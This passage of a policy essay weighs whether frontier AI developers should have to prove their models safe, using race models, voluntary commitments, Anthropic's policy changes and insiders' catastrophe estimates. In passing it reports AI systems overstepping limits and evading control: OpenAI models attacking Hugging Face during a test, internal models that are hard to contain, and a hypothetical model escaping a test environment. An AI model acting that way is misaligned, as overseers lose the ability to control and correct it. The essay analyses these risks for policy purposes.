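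Publishing a model's weights should require the most evidence, and the speed and scale of potential harm best support putting the burden of persuasion on the developer in this case. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer may still be able to offer the model as a hosted service while it gathers better evidence, so the delay need not deprive the public of the model altogether.

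## Can voluntary commitments take the place of a legal duty?

AI companies have already promised to do much of what a law might require. They have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, agreed to outside evaluation and sometimes held models back. If they keep these promises, a legal duty might add little except paperwork. Competition is the main reason to doubt that they will, because a company that waits for better evidence may lose to one that doesn't.

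### A race between two firms

Suppose two equally skilled firms are racing to build a powerful AI system, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. Each firm can test its system properly, which takes time, or skip the tests. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips, it wins. If the winner skipped the tests, its system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which destroys the prize and costs each firm 200.

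| A firm's average payoff | Its rival tests | Its rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 50 | −20 |
| It skips | 70 | 25 |

If both firms test, each gets an average of 50, half the prize of 100. If only one skips testing, it has a 90% chance of winning the whole prize and a 10% chance of losing 200, for an average of 90 − 20 = 70. Its rival can't win the prize but still bears the risk of disaster, so it averages −20. If both skip, each averages half of 90 minus the same 20, or 25.

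Skipping is better whatever the rival does, because a firm that skips gets 70 instead of 50 if the rival tests, and 25 instead of −20 if the rival skips. So both firms skip and get 25 each, though they would each get 50 if both tested. Both know the risk exactly and would prefer that everyone test, so the result doesn't depend on recklessness or ignorance.

A promise to test doesn't change these payoffs, but a penalty for skipping does. If every violation is penalized, a penalty just over 20 removes the gain from being the only firm to skip. But a firm that expected its rival to skip would still do so, because testing would lower its payoff by 45, which is more than the penalty. A penalty above 45 makes testing better in both cases. A regulator that catches only half of violations needs a penalty above 90, and the firm has to be able to pay it.

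The game also shows why one careful firm may not make anyone safer. A firm that skips alone always wins, so the chance of disaster is 10% whether one firm skips or both do.

Real companies may have more reason to cooperate than these two. If skipping tests carried more than about a 17% chance of disaster, a firm that trusted its rival to test would want to test too, so a credible promise could be enough. Companies also race repeatedly. Suppose each firm tests until its rival skips, then skips in every later round. A firm that cheats gains 20 once but loses 25 in each later round, so it should keep testing if it values each round at least 44% as much as the one before.

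But this works only if firms can tell whether their rivals really tested and if no single round is decisive. A company that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead has little reason to worry about how its rivals will respond.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models a more general race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its system doesn't cause a disaster.

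A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), or 1 if that is lower. Here n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the safety level is 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. In the two-team case, either halving the enmity or doubling μ raises the safety level to 1, which removes the danger.

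Information can make the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses a safety level equal to that skill divided by (ne − e + 1). With two teams and full enmity, the winner's skill averages 2/3 and its safety level is half that, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. If everyone's skill is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose more safety, the second team would have a reason to reduce its own safety and overtake it. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80%.

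In the model, the dangerous information is about companies' skill, so the result is an argument against only some kinds of disclosure. Information about precautions could reduce the danger, because a company that can see its rivals testing has less reason to fear that testing will make it lose. A law could require companies to publish their precautions and report their most sensitive capability results confidentially to a regulator.

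In the model, a law requiring full safety would slow every team equally, so the most skilled team would still win and there would be no disaster. The model is too simple, since nobody can make a real system completely safe. Safety work can also improve a product, and the company in second place usually gets plenty of customers. Both weaken the pressure to cut corners, so companies' actual behavior is worth checking.

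### What companies did with earlier promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting their weights. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

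The scores measure only what companies disclosed. A company could guard its weights well and say nothing about it, partly because publishing the details might help thieves. So a zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. But nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept the promise, so a rival deciding whether to take the same precaution can't rely on that promise.

Twelve companies made more detailed promises after a 2024 summit in Seoul by publishing frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

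That standard is demanding for a young industry, and the scores are for written commitments, which can differ from what a company does. Comparing companies with what their peers had already promised may be more useful. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance measures, such as risk officers and internal audits, which companies could copy from other industries where they are well established. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits.

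The frameworks' wording also left companies a lot of freedom. Stelling and colleagues found that most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Several measured a company's risk relative to its competitors', so if every company became less careful, each could still say it met its own standard.

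California now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, which turns some of these promises into legal duties. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If the prize in the two-firm game were worth $100 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $45 billion, which is 45,000 times the maximum fine. Bad publicity might add to the total penalty, but probably not by that much. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a vague promise is hard to violate. And a company can remove an inconvenient promise as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

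### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, published in 2023, contained one of the industry's strongest voluntary commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omits this promise.

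The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives a reason that closely resembles the two-firm game. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

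Anthropic's announcement of the change (2026) added three more specific reasons: it had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to provide. For example, a report by the research organization RAND had found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

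Thresholds are hard to apply when the evidence is inconclusive, which is the problem a burden of persuasion is meant to resolve. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the models posed little risk. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence of high risk either. The results of a long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. In these cases the company assumed the risk was high and added the safeguards, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to do the same.

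The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it will follow the industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a safety roadmap, with goals that the company describes as public but not binding, and a risk report every three to six months.

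Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that nothing in the policy stops a release. The policy calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but Anthropic judges its own argument. Anthropic promises to make that argument when it has a clear lead, and to at least match competitors that have strong protections. Mowshowitz points out that it makes no such promise for the most likely case, in which it has no significant lead and a strong competitor is less careful. In the race models, this is also the case with the most pressure to cut corners.

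Withdrawing the promise openly was more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it later. But a company that just wanted to be free of the promise could have given the same reasons, and Mowshowitz says many people had relied on it when making important decisions. Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times between April and July. Some of those revisions may have improved it, but outsiders can't plan around a promise that the company can rewrite this easily.

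Anthropic had the highest score of the twelve companies and has called for more regulation than most of them. If Anthropic doesn't think it can safely promise to pause alone, it would be unwise to expect its less cautious competitors to make that promise.

### The White House Accord

The US government's main response to the AI safety failures of 2026 was another set of voluntary commitments. On September 29 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

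At first the Accord had no dates. On December 3 Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Deadlines make it much easier to see whether a company has kept its word, and a company that misses one will have to explain itself to a government it wants to please. But the deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the one for the standards. The companies also choose their own auditors, and nothing in the Accord would keep a model off the market if an auditor found a problem.

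The voluntary review scheme from Trump's June executive order was harder to assess because it was confidential. On September 9, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish it. If competitors and the public don't know what a company has agreed to, they can't tell whether it is complying.

Voluntary commitments can also make a law less likely by giving politicians grounds to say it isn't needed. After the companies signed the Accord, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". The Accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, so its text is consistent with either view.

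### Fourteen days alone, or sixty by law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) concluded that the industry needed to slow down and blamed commercial incentives for a possible "race to the bottom". The essay called for immediate action because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face during a test. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet.

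The essay proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democratic governments and industry coordinate on standards and pace, and that the US try to coordinate with China. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei noted that some useful agreements between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. So even companies that trusted one another might need government help to slow down together.

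On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law:

- **Risk assessments:** developers would assess a frontier model's risks each time they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models.
- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have.
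- **A speed limit:** developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones.
- **Pacing:** the law would block training or deployment above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. During that time, it won't use a new frontier model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

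The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the difference to investors and competition. The race models predict the same pattern. A company that waits 75 days on its own could lose most of a three-month lead, but no company falls behind the others if they all have to wait.

But the difference doesn't prove that Anthropic could manage only 14 days. It also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models. According to The Straits Times, the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the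 delay was a real sacrifice that no law required.

A delay to one stage of the work may still slow progress very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to compare the steps. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The waiting periods did more:

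| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges. They also assume that companies keep to the waiting period throughout a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities, when they would be most tempted to abandon it.

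Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI escapes control after six more generations of models, waiting 14 days per generation gains humanity 84 days. By the same calculation, the proposed legal wait would gain 360 to 540 days. Häggström argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

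In the two-firm game, stopping alone would achieve nothing because the other firm would win just as quickly. Häggström could reply that real rivals don't automatically take the leader's place, because they learn from its products, and that a leading company that stopped would get governments' attention. Whether one company should stop on its own therefore depends mostly on how its rivals and governments would respond. Nobody knows how they would, so it would be risky for public policy to rely on a company stopping voluntarily.

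### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer. In what he calls a "race to the top", one company adopts a responsible practice and shows it is possible. Some people choose to work there because of it, and Amodei asks new recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

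In the two-firm game, a reputational reward for testing works like a penalty for skipping. If a good reputation is worth more than 45 to a firm, the firm will test regardless of what its rival does. If it is worth between 20 and 45, the firm will test if it expects its rival to test too. The reward could be fairly large where talented researchers are scarce and care about safety.

There is good evidence that some practices spread this way. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy. Some companies also introduced filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. Such practices later influenced laws in California and New York and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses voluntary commitments as public relations. When companies test an idea first and show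 that it works, legislators can require it with more confidence.

The practices that spread tended to be affordable. Anthropic says its safeguards against biological weapons came at a reasonable cost to the company. Stopping training while rivals continued could have put Anthropic behind them, and it withdrew its promise to do so before it had to act on it. The gap between the typical framework and the industry's best practices also suggests that the race to the top is slow, even for inexpensive measures such as internal audits.

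Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, is a stronger example. The company probably gave up significant revenue by limiting access, though no law required it to. But limiting access is a smaller sacrifice for a leading company than a pause would be, because it can keep using the model internally while others catch up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, too, the leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead. A company's restraint while it is ahead is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

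Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade if the "top" that companies are racing toward is still far from safe enough. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That may be true, but outsiders can't observe how dangerous the industry would be if Anthropic had never existed.

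Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. Karpf also expects embedded evaluators to lose their independence without legal backing. Evaluators paid by the companies will depend on them, and if evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with its client Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. The comparison is harsh, but the evaluators would have a conflict of interest even if everyone involved meant well.

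### A binding rule or a reversed burden?

The race argument strongly supports making safety duties compulsory. A voluntary promise is weakest when keeping it burdens a company and not its rivals, and a law can put the same burden on all of them. But a law binds only companies within its reach, so competition from abroad remains a problem.

If the model is right, companies should want a rule that binds them together, since each gets 50 when both test and 25 when both skip testing. Amodei says he wants legislation, and Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably to his September essay. But a company can want a law and still lobby for a weak one, as critics accused Anthropic of doing with its leaked bill.

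It doesn't follow that developers should have to prove their models are safe. In the two-firm game, any enforced rule against skipping tests solves the problem, including one that lets both firms release after an inconclusive result. Amodei's speed limit doesn't involve a burden of persuasion. Whatever the evidence shows, a developer can use its model to build the next one after 60 or 90 days unless the agency has extended the wait. His testing principle would let the government block models that present an unacceptable risk, which suggests that the government would have to show the risk. Only the pacing principle might put the burden on developers, depending on who has to show that safety has kept up with capability.

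Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research than make each advance depend on a safety case. People will dispute whether a model is safe enough, given the current state of risk assessment. An inspector could more easily check whether a company has exceeded its computing limit. The race argument gives some support to this view, because a penalty deters cheating only if companies expect the regulator to detect and prove it.

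Requiring approval also makes violations easy to prove, because a company either had permission or didn't. The regulator has to make the difficult judgment earlier, deciding whether the evidence is good enough while the developer waits.

Competition is one reason to put the burden of persuasion on developers. A company that is allowed to release a system after an inconclusive test has little reason to test more thoroughly, and even less in a close race, where further testing would delay it but not its rival. If companies had to wait after an inconclusive test, competition would push them to produce better evidence quickly.

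Anthropic's 2026 policy comes close to recommending a reversed burden for the whole industry. It says frontier developers should make strong arguments that their models won't cause various catastrophes. It also says the best approach is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and "which such arguments are adequate". If that decision were legally binding and a developer had to wait until its argument was judged adequate, the developer would bear the burden of persuasion. Under the policy Anthropic actually follows, Anthropic makes that decision itself.

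## Do developers' own estimates of catastrophe count against them?

Some people who run or advise frontier AI companies put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Advocates of placing the burden of proof on developers can argue that these people's own estimates justify it, because a company can't reasonably warn that its technology may end civilization and then ask for the benefit of the doubt when a test is inconclusive.

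The argument also helps show that the threat is realistic, which is a requirement for precaution. A developer can hardly call a threat fanciful if its own chief executive has put the chance of it at 25%.

### The record since 2023

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Wasil and colleagues also quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Neither statement included a numerical estimate of the risk.

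Amodei has given numerical estimates of the risk of catastrophe at least four times. Fortune (2023) quotes one from July of that year, and Wasil and colleagues cite another from a podcast that October. Two more appear in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) and in a transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano also gave numbers in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its nonprofit board that week and published his estimates in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He gave further figures in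 November, reported in Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, and Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

| Date | Speaker | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "that this will go wrong" |
| October 2023 | Amodei | 10–25% | A civilization-scale catastrophe |
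| September 2025 | Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| June 2026 | Amodei | 10–25% | Civilizational collapse |
| September 2026 | Hubinger | ">10%" | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| September 2026 | Christiano | 4% and 15% | Irreversible loss of control within one year and within three |
| November 10, 2026 | Christiano | "maybe 20 percent" | AI misalignment leaving people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally within a year |
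| November 16, 2026 | Christiano | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | An AI takeover within a year |

The apparent jump in Christiano's estimate from 4% to 10% in ten weeks may overstate how much his view changed, because 4% is also more like 10% than 1%. It is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. Constantin reports that recent events, including hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month, had changed his view, but the two statements don't show by how much. Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that Christiano also told his Toronto audience on November 10 that for most of them, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so this implies a lifetime risk of dying from an AI accident of roughly a quarter or more.

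Other leaders give low numbers or none. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's estimate is about 20%, but that Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Altman gave no number when Axios (2026) interviewed him in September. He said the industry was "sailing in unknown waters" but that things had gone better than people expected. A law that put the burden of proof only on companies with worried leaders would exempt the companies whose leaders worry least, and those companies may also be the least careful.

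### How far above accepted limits?

A 10% chance of catastrophe is 10,000 times the illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

But the comparison is rough, because the estimates cover a whole industry over a decade or more, while safety limits usually apply to one plant or one developer. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year. If 50 new models a year contributed equally, each would add a risk of about 1 in 5,000, which is 20 times the limit rather than 10,000 times.

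The same adjustment changes the comparison with reactors. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors were exactly at the US design limit of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years, the chance of at least one such accident in the next decade would be about 36%, higher than most of the AI estimates. But core damage can be far less harmful than an AI catastrophe. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, and nobody died as a direct result.

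Comparing one person's chance of being killed is more informative. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the UK's limits for nuclear plants, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. If Hubinger is right, AI exposes everyone to a risk of at least 1% a year on average, which is 100 times the higher limit. Dividing this risk equally among six leading developers still leaves each at about 17 times that limit. Each would exceed it even if Hubinger's estimate were ten times too high.

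Dividing the risk equally among companies is unrealistic, since one careless company could account for most of it. The risk probably also varies between models. Hubinger and Christiano are mainly worried about superintelligence, so the average overstates the danger from an ordinary new chatbot and understates the danger from a system that could automate AI research. Their estimates are therefore a better reason to demand evidence before a company builds or internally uses such a system than before it releases a slightly better chatbot.

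### Marketing, guesses and conditions

Frightening estimates could be good for business because they imply that the technology is powerful. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or "fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Others suspect that the warnings are meant to bring in rules that would help Anthropic control the industry. Fortune (2025) describes an interview in which Amodei angrily denied this. Lennard (2026) objects in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich.

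Marketing doesn't explain all of this well. Coxon left the industry. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one, which is unlikely to attract customers. The warnings can also cost companies money. 凤凰网 reports that AI-related shares fell around the world on September 14, after leaders of some of the biggest companies called for slower development. If a company exaggerates the danger to attract customers, regulators have less reason to trust what it says about safety, so they should ask for evidence.

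A better objection is that the numbers are guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who puts the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone giving such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Amodei's range was the same in June 2026 as in 2023, although AI had changed enormously. His estimate looks more like a gut feeling than the output of a model, though the good and bad news may have canceled out. Christiano says his numbers are subjective and don't come from a model that produces precise or stable estimates.

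A guess can still be a reason to worry. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 20% should report about 10%. They may be very unsure, but to justify a limit of 1 in 100,000 they would have to be almost certain that the 20% figure is wrong.

The estimates also depend on what people do. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In September he said an extra year or two "could greatly reduce the risk" if developers used it to advance alignment, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

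Suppose an insider thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% if companies race and 2% if they take strong precautions, and considers the two equally likely. The insider will report 11%, although the risk is not 11% in either case. That is a good reason not to use the 11% against a company that has taken the precautions. But it is hardly a reason to oppose regulation, because a law that guaranteed the precautions would lower the insider's own estimate to 2%. A developer that claims the lower risk should be able to show that it has taken the precautions.

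### Researchers and forecasters

People who work on AI safety may have chosen the job because they were already worried, so it helps to ask others. The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2022. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about this happening through a loss of control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10%. The narrower wording doubled the estimate when it should have lowered it, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction.

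In a more recent survey, MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked experts about catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030 if companies continue as they are. Scribner's chart of the results shows estimates from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. These are high for such a short period, but catastrophic harm is a much broader category than extinction.

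Professional forecasters have been far less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged.

Neither group has a record of predicting extinctions, but we can partly check their judgment against their forecasts of AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, which is a reason to raise their estimate of the danger somewhat. But this doesn't show that they were wrong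 about how well people would handle the technology.

Even a 0.38% risk by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which falls between the UK's nuclear limits for unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues write that many industries require companies to reduce risks in this range until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. So even the most optimistic of these groups' estimates is a reason for compulsory precautions, though a weaker one for stopping development until somebody proves it safe.

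### What insiders know

Insiders know how their companies work, but nobody has special knowledge of the probability of extinction. Insiders' descriptions of current problems should therefore carry more weight than their estimates of that probability.

Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in September that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and said that senior employees are the most concerned. Christiano wrote that he didn't think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He also said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained access to internal systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, which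 a regulator could check, unlike an estimate that the chance of extinction is 10%.

More than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Nolan puts the number at over 1,300. The letter is good evidence that concern extends well beyond a few safety specialists. But someone can want the ability to slow down without thinking disaster is likely, so the signatures are weak evidence of how large the risk is.

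In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found those models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. These reports are closer to what a regulator needs than any industry-wide percentage because they concern particular models and their test results, which the regulator should ask to see.

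### Are these statements admissions?

Lawyers sometimes speak of an "admission against interest", a phrase that conflates two rules in US evidence law. One lets a court hear a damaging statement from someone who can't testify, on the theory that people rarely say things that harm themselves unless they believe what they're saying. The other lets one side in a lawsuit use its opponent's statements against it, whether or not they were damaging when made.

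The second rule fits better. A court could probably hear Amodei's estimates in a case against Anthropic. It could probably also hear what Hubinger and Marks wrote, even though Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity, because the rule covers what people say about matters within their jobs while they are employed. Statements Coxon made after leaving wouldn't qualify. Christiano is a harder case, since he is a board member who said he was speaking as a private citizen.

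Admitting a statement as evidence doesn't make it true or shift the burden of proof. Anthropic could reply that Amodei was guessing about the whole industry. The theory behind the first rule also fits poorly with a company that may gain customers, recruits or political influence by sounding worried. It fits Christiano better, since he criticized the industry, including OpenAI, on the day he joined OpenAI's board, but even a sincere statement proves only what the speaker believes.

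A company's beliefs can matter a great deal in a lawsuit because recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, can expose it to punitive damages. A company whose leader has spoken of a 25% chance of disaster would struggle to claim it had never considered the danger. It could still argue that the model in question was safe or that its precautions were reasonable.

Legislators don't have to follow the rules of evidence, and for them these statements are a good reason to require developers to produce evidence and to reject the claim that catastrophe is too fanciful to regulate. The statements are a weaker reason to give developers the burden of persuasion, because an estimate for the whole industry doesn't show who should lose when the evidence about one model is unclear. They also don't help much in choosing a standard of proof.

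### Teaching companies to keep quiet

If politicians and courts use candid estimates against companies, lawyers will advise executives to stop giving estimates. A developer whose leader never gives one would then look safer than Anthropic, whether or not it was. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks. Punishing companies for being honest about those risks would encourage them to lie again.

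US law already deals with a similar problem. If a shop repairs a broken step after a customer falls, the customer generally can't use the repair to prove negligence, because otherwise shops might put off repairs. Congress could protect honest risk estimates in the same way, while still letting courts use the test results behind them. Courts would lose some useful evidence about recklessness, but that would probably be worth it if the estimates helped regulators find problems earlier.

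Congress could also make every developer publish an estimate, so that no company stood out for being honest. They would all have to answer the same question, such as how likely AI is to kill at least a billion people in the next ten years, with the precautions now in place and with stronger ones. They would also have to explain their answers and report how much their senior researchers disagreed.

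Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to tell investors about significant risks, and Fortune reports that the risk factors in Anthropic's filing include "the end of humanity". So a legal duty can get a company to disclose something very awkward. But these lists rarely include probabilities, and companies fill them with remote dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits. A reader can't tell from such a list whether the company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% or one in a billion.

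Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. For example, a company that can't proceed with an estimate above 1 in 100,000 would have an incentive to report 1 in 200,000.

One partial solution is to reward accurate forecasts of smaller events. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 20% chance that a model will escape a test environment in the next six months. The regulator could charge a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an escape as 1 and no escape as 0. An honest forecast of 20% has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, which is lower than the roughly 0.18 expected from a forecast of 5%. This method can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the penalty. It also wouldn't stop a company from lying if billions of dollars depended on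 the forecast.

So regulators should use published estimates to decide what to investigate, but not as an automatic test of whether a model may proceed. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend using risk estimates to inform decisions, but not to determine them until the estimates are more reliable. An independent evaluator could survey a developer's staff anonymously, which would make it harder for managers to choose the number. If the staff's estimates were much higher than the company's, the evaluator could ask why.

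Giving developers the burden of persuasion would also make silence less useful to them, since a company that said nothing couldn't release its model. The company would still have a reason to silence an employee whose doubts might defeat its case, so the employee would need legal protection for reporting those doubts to the regulator.

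## Could any developer meet the burden today?

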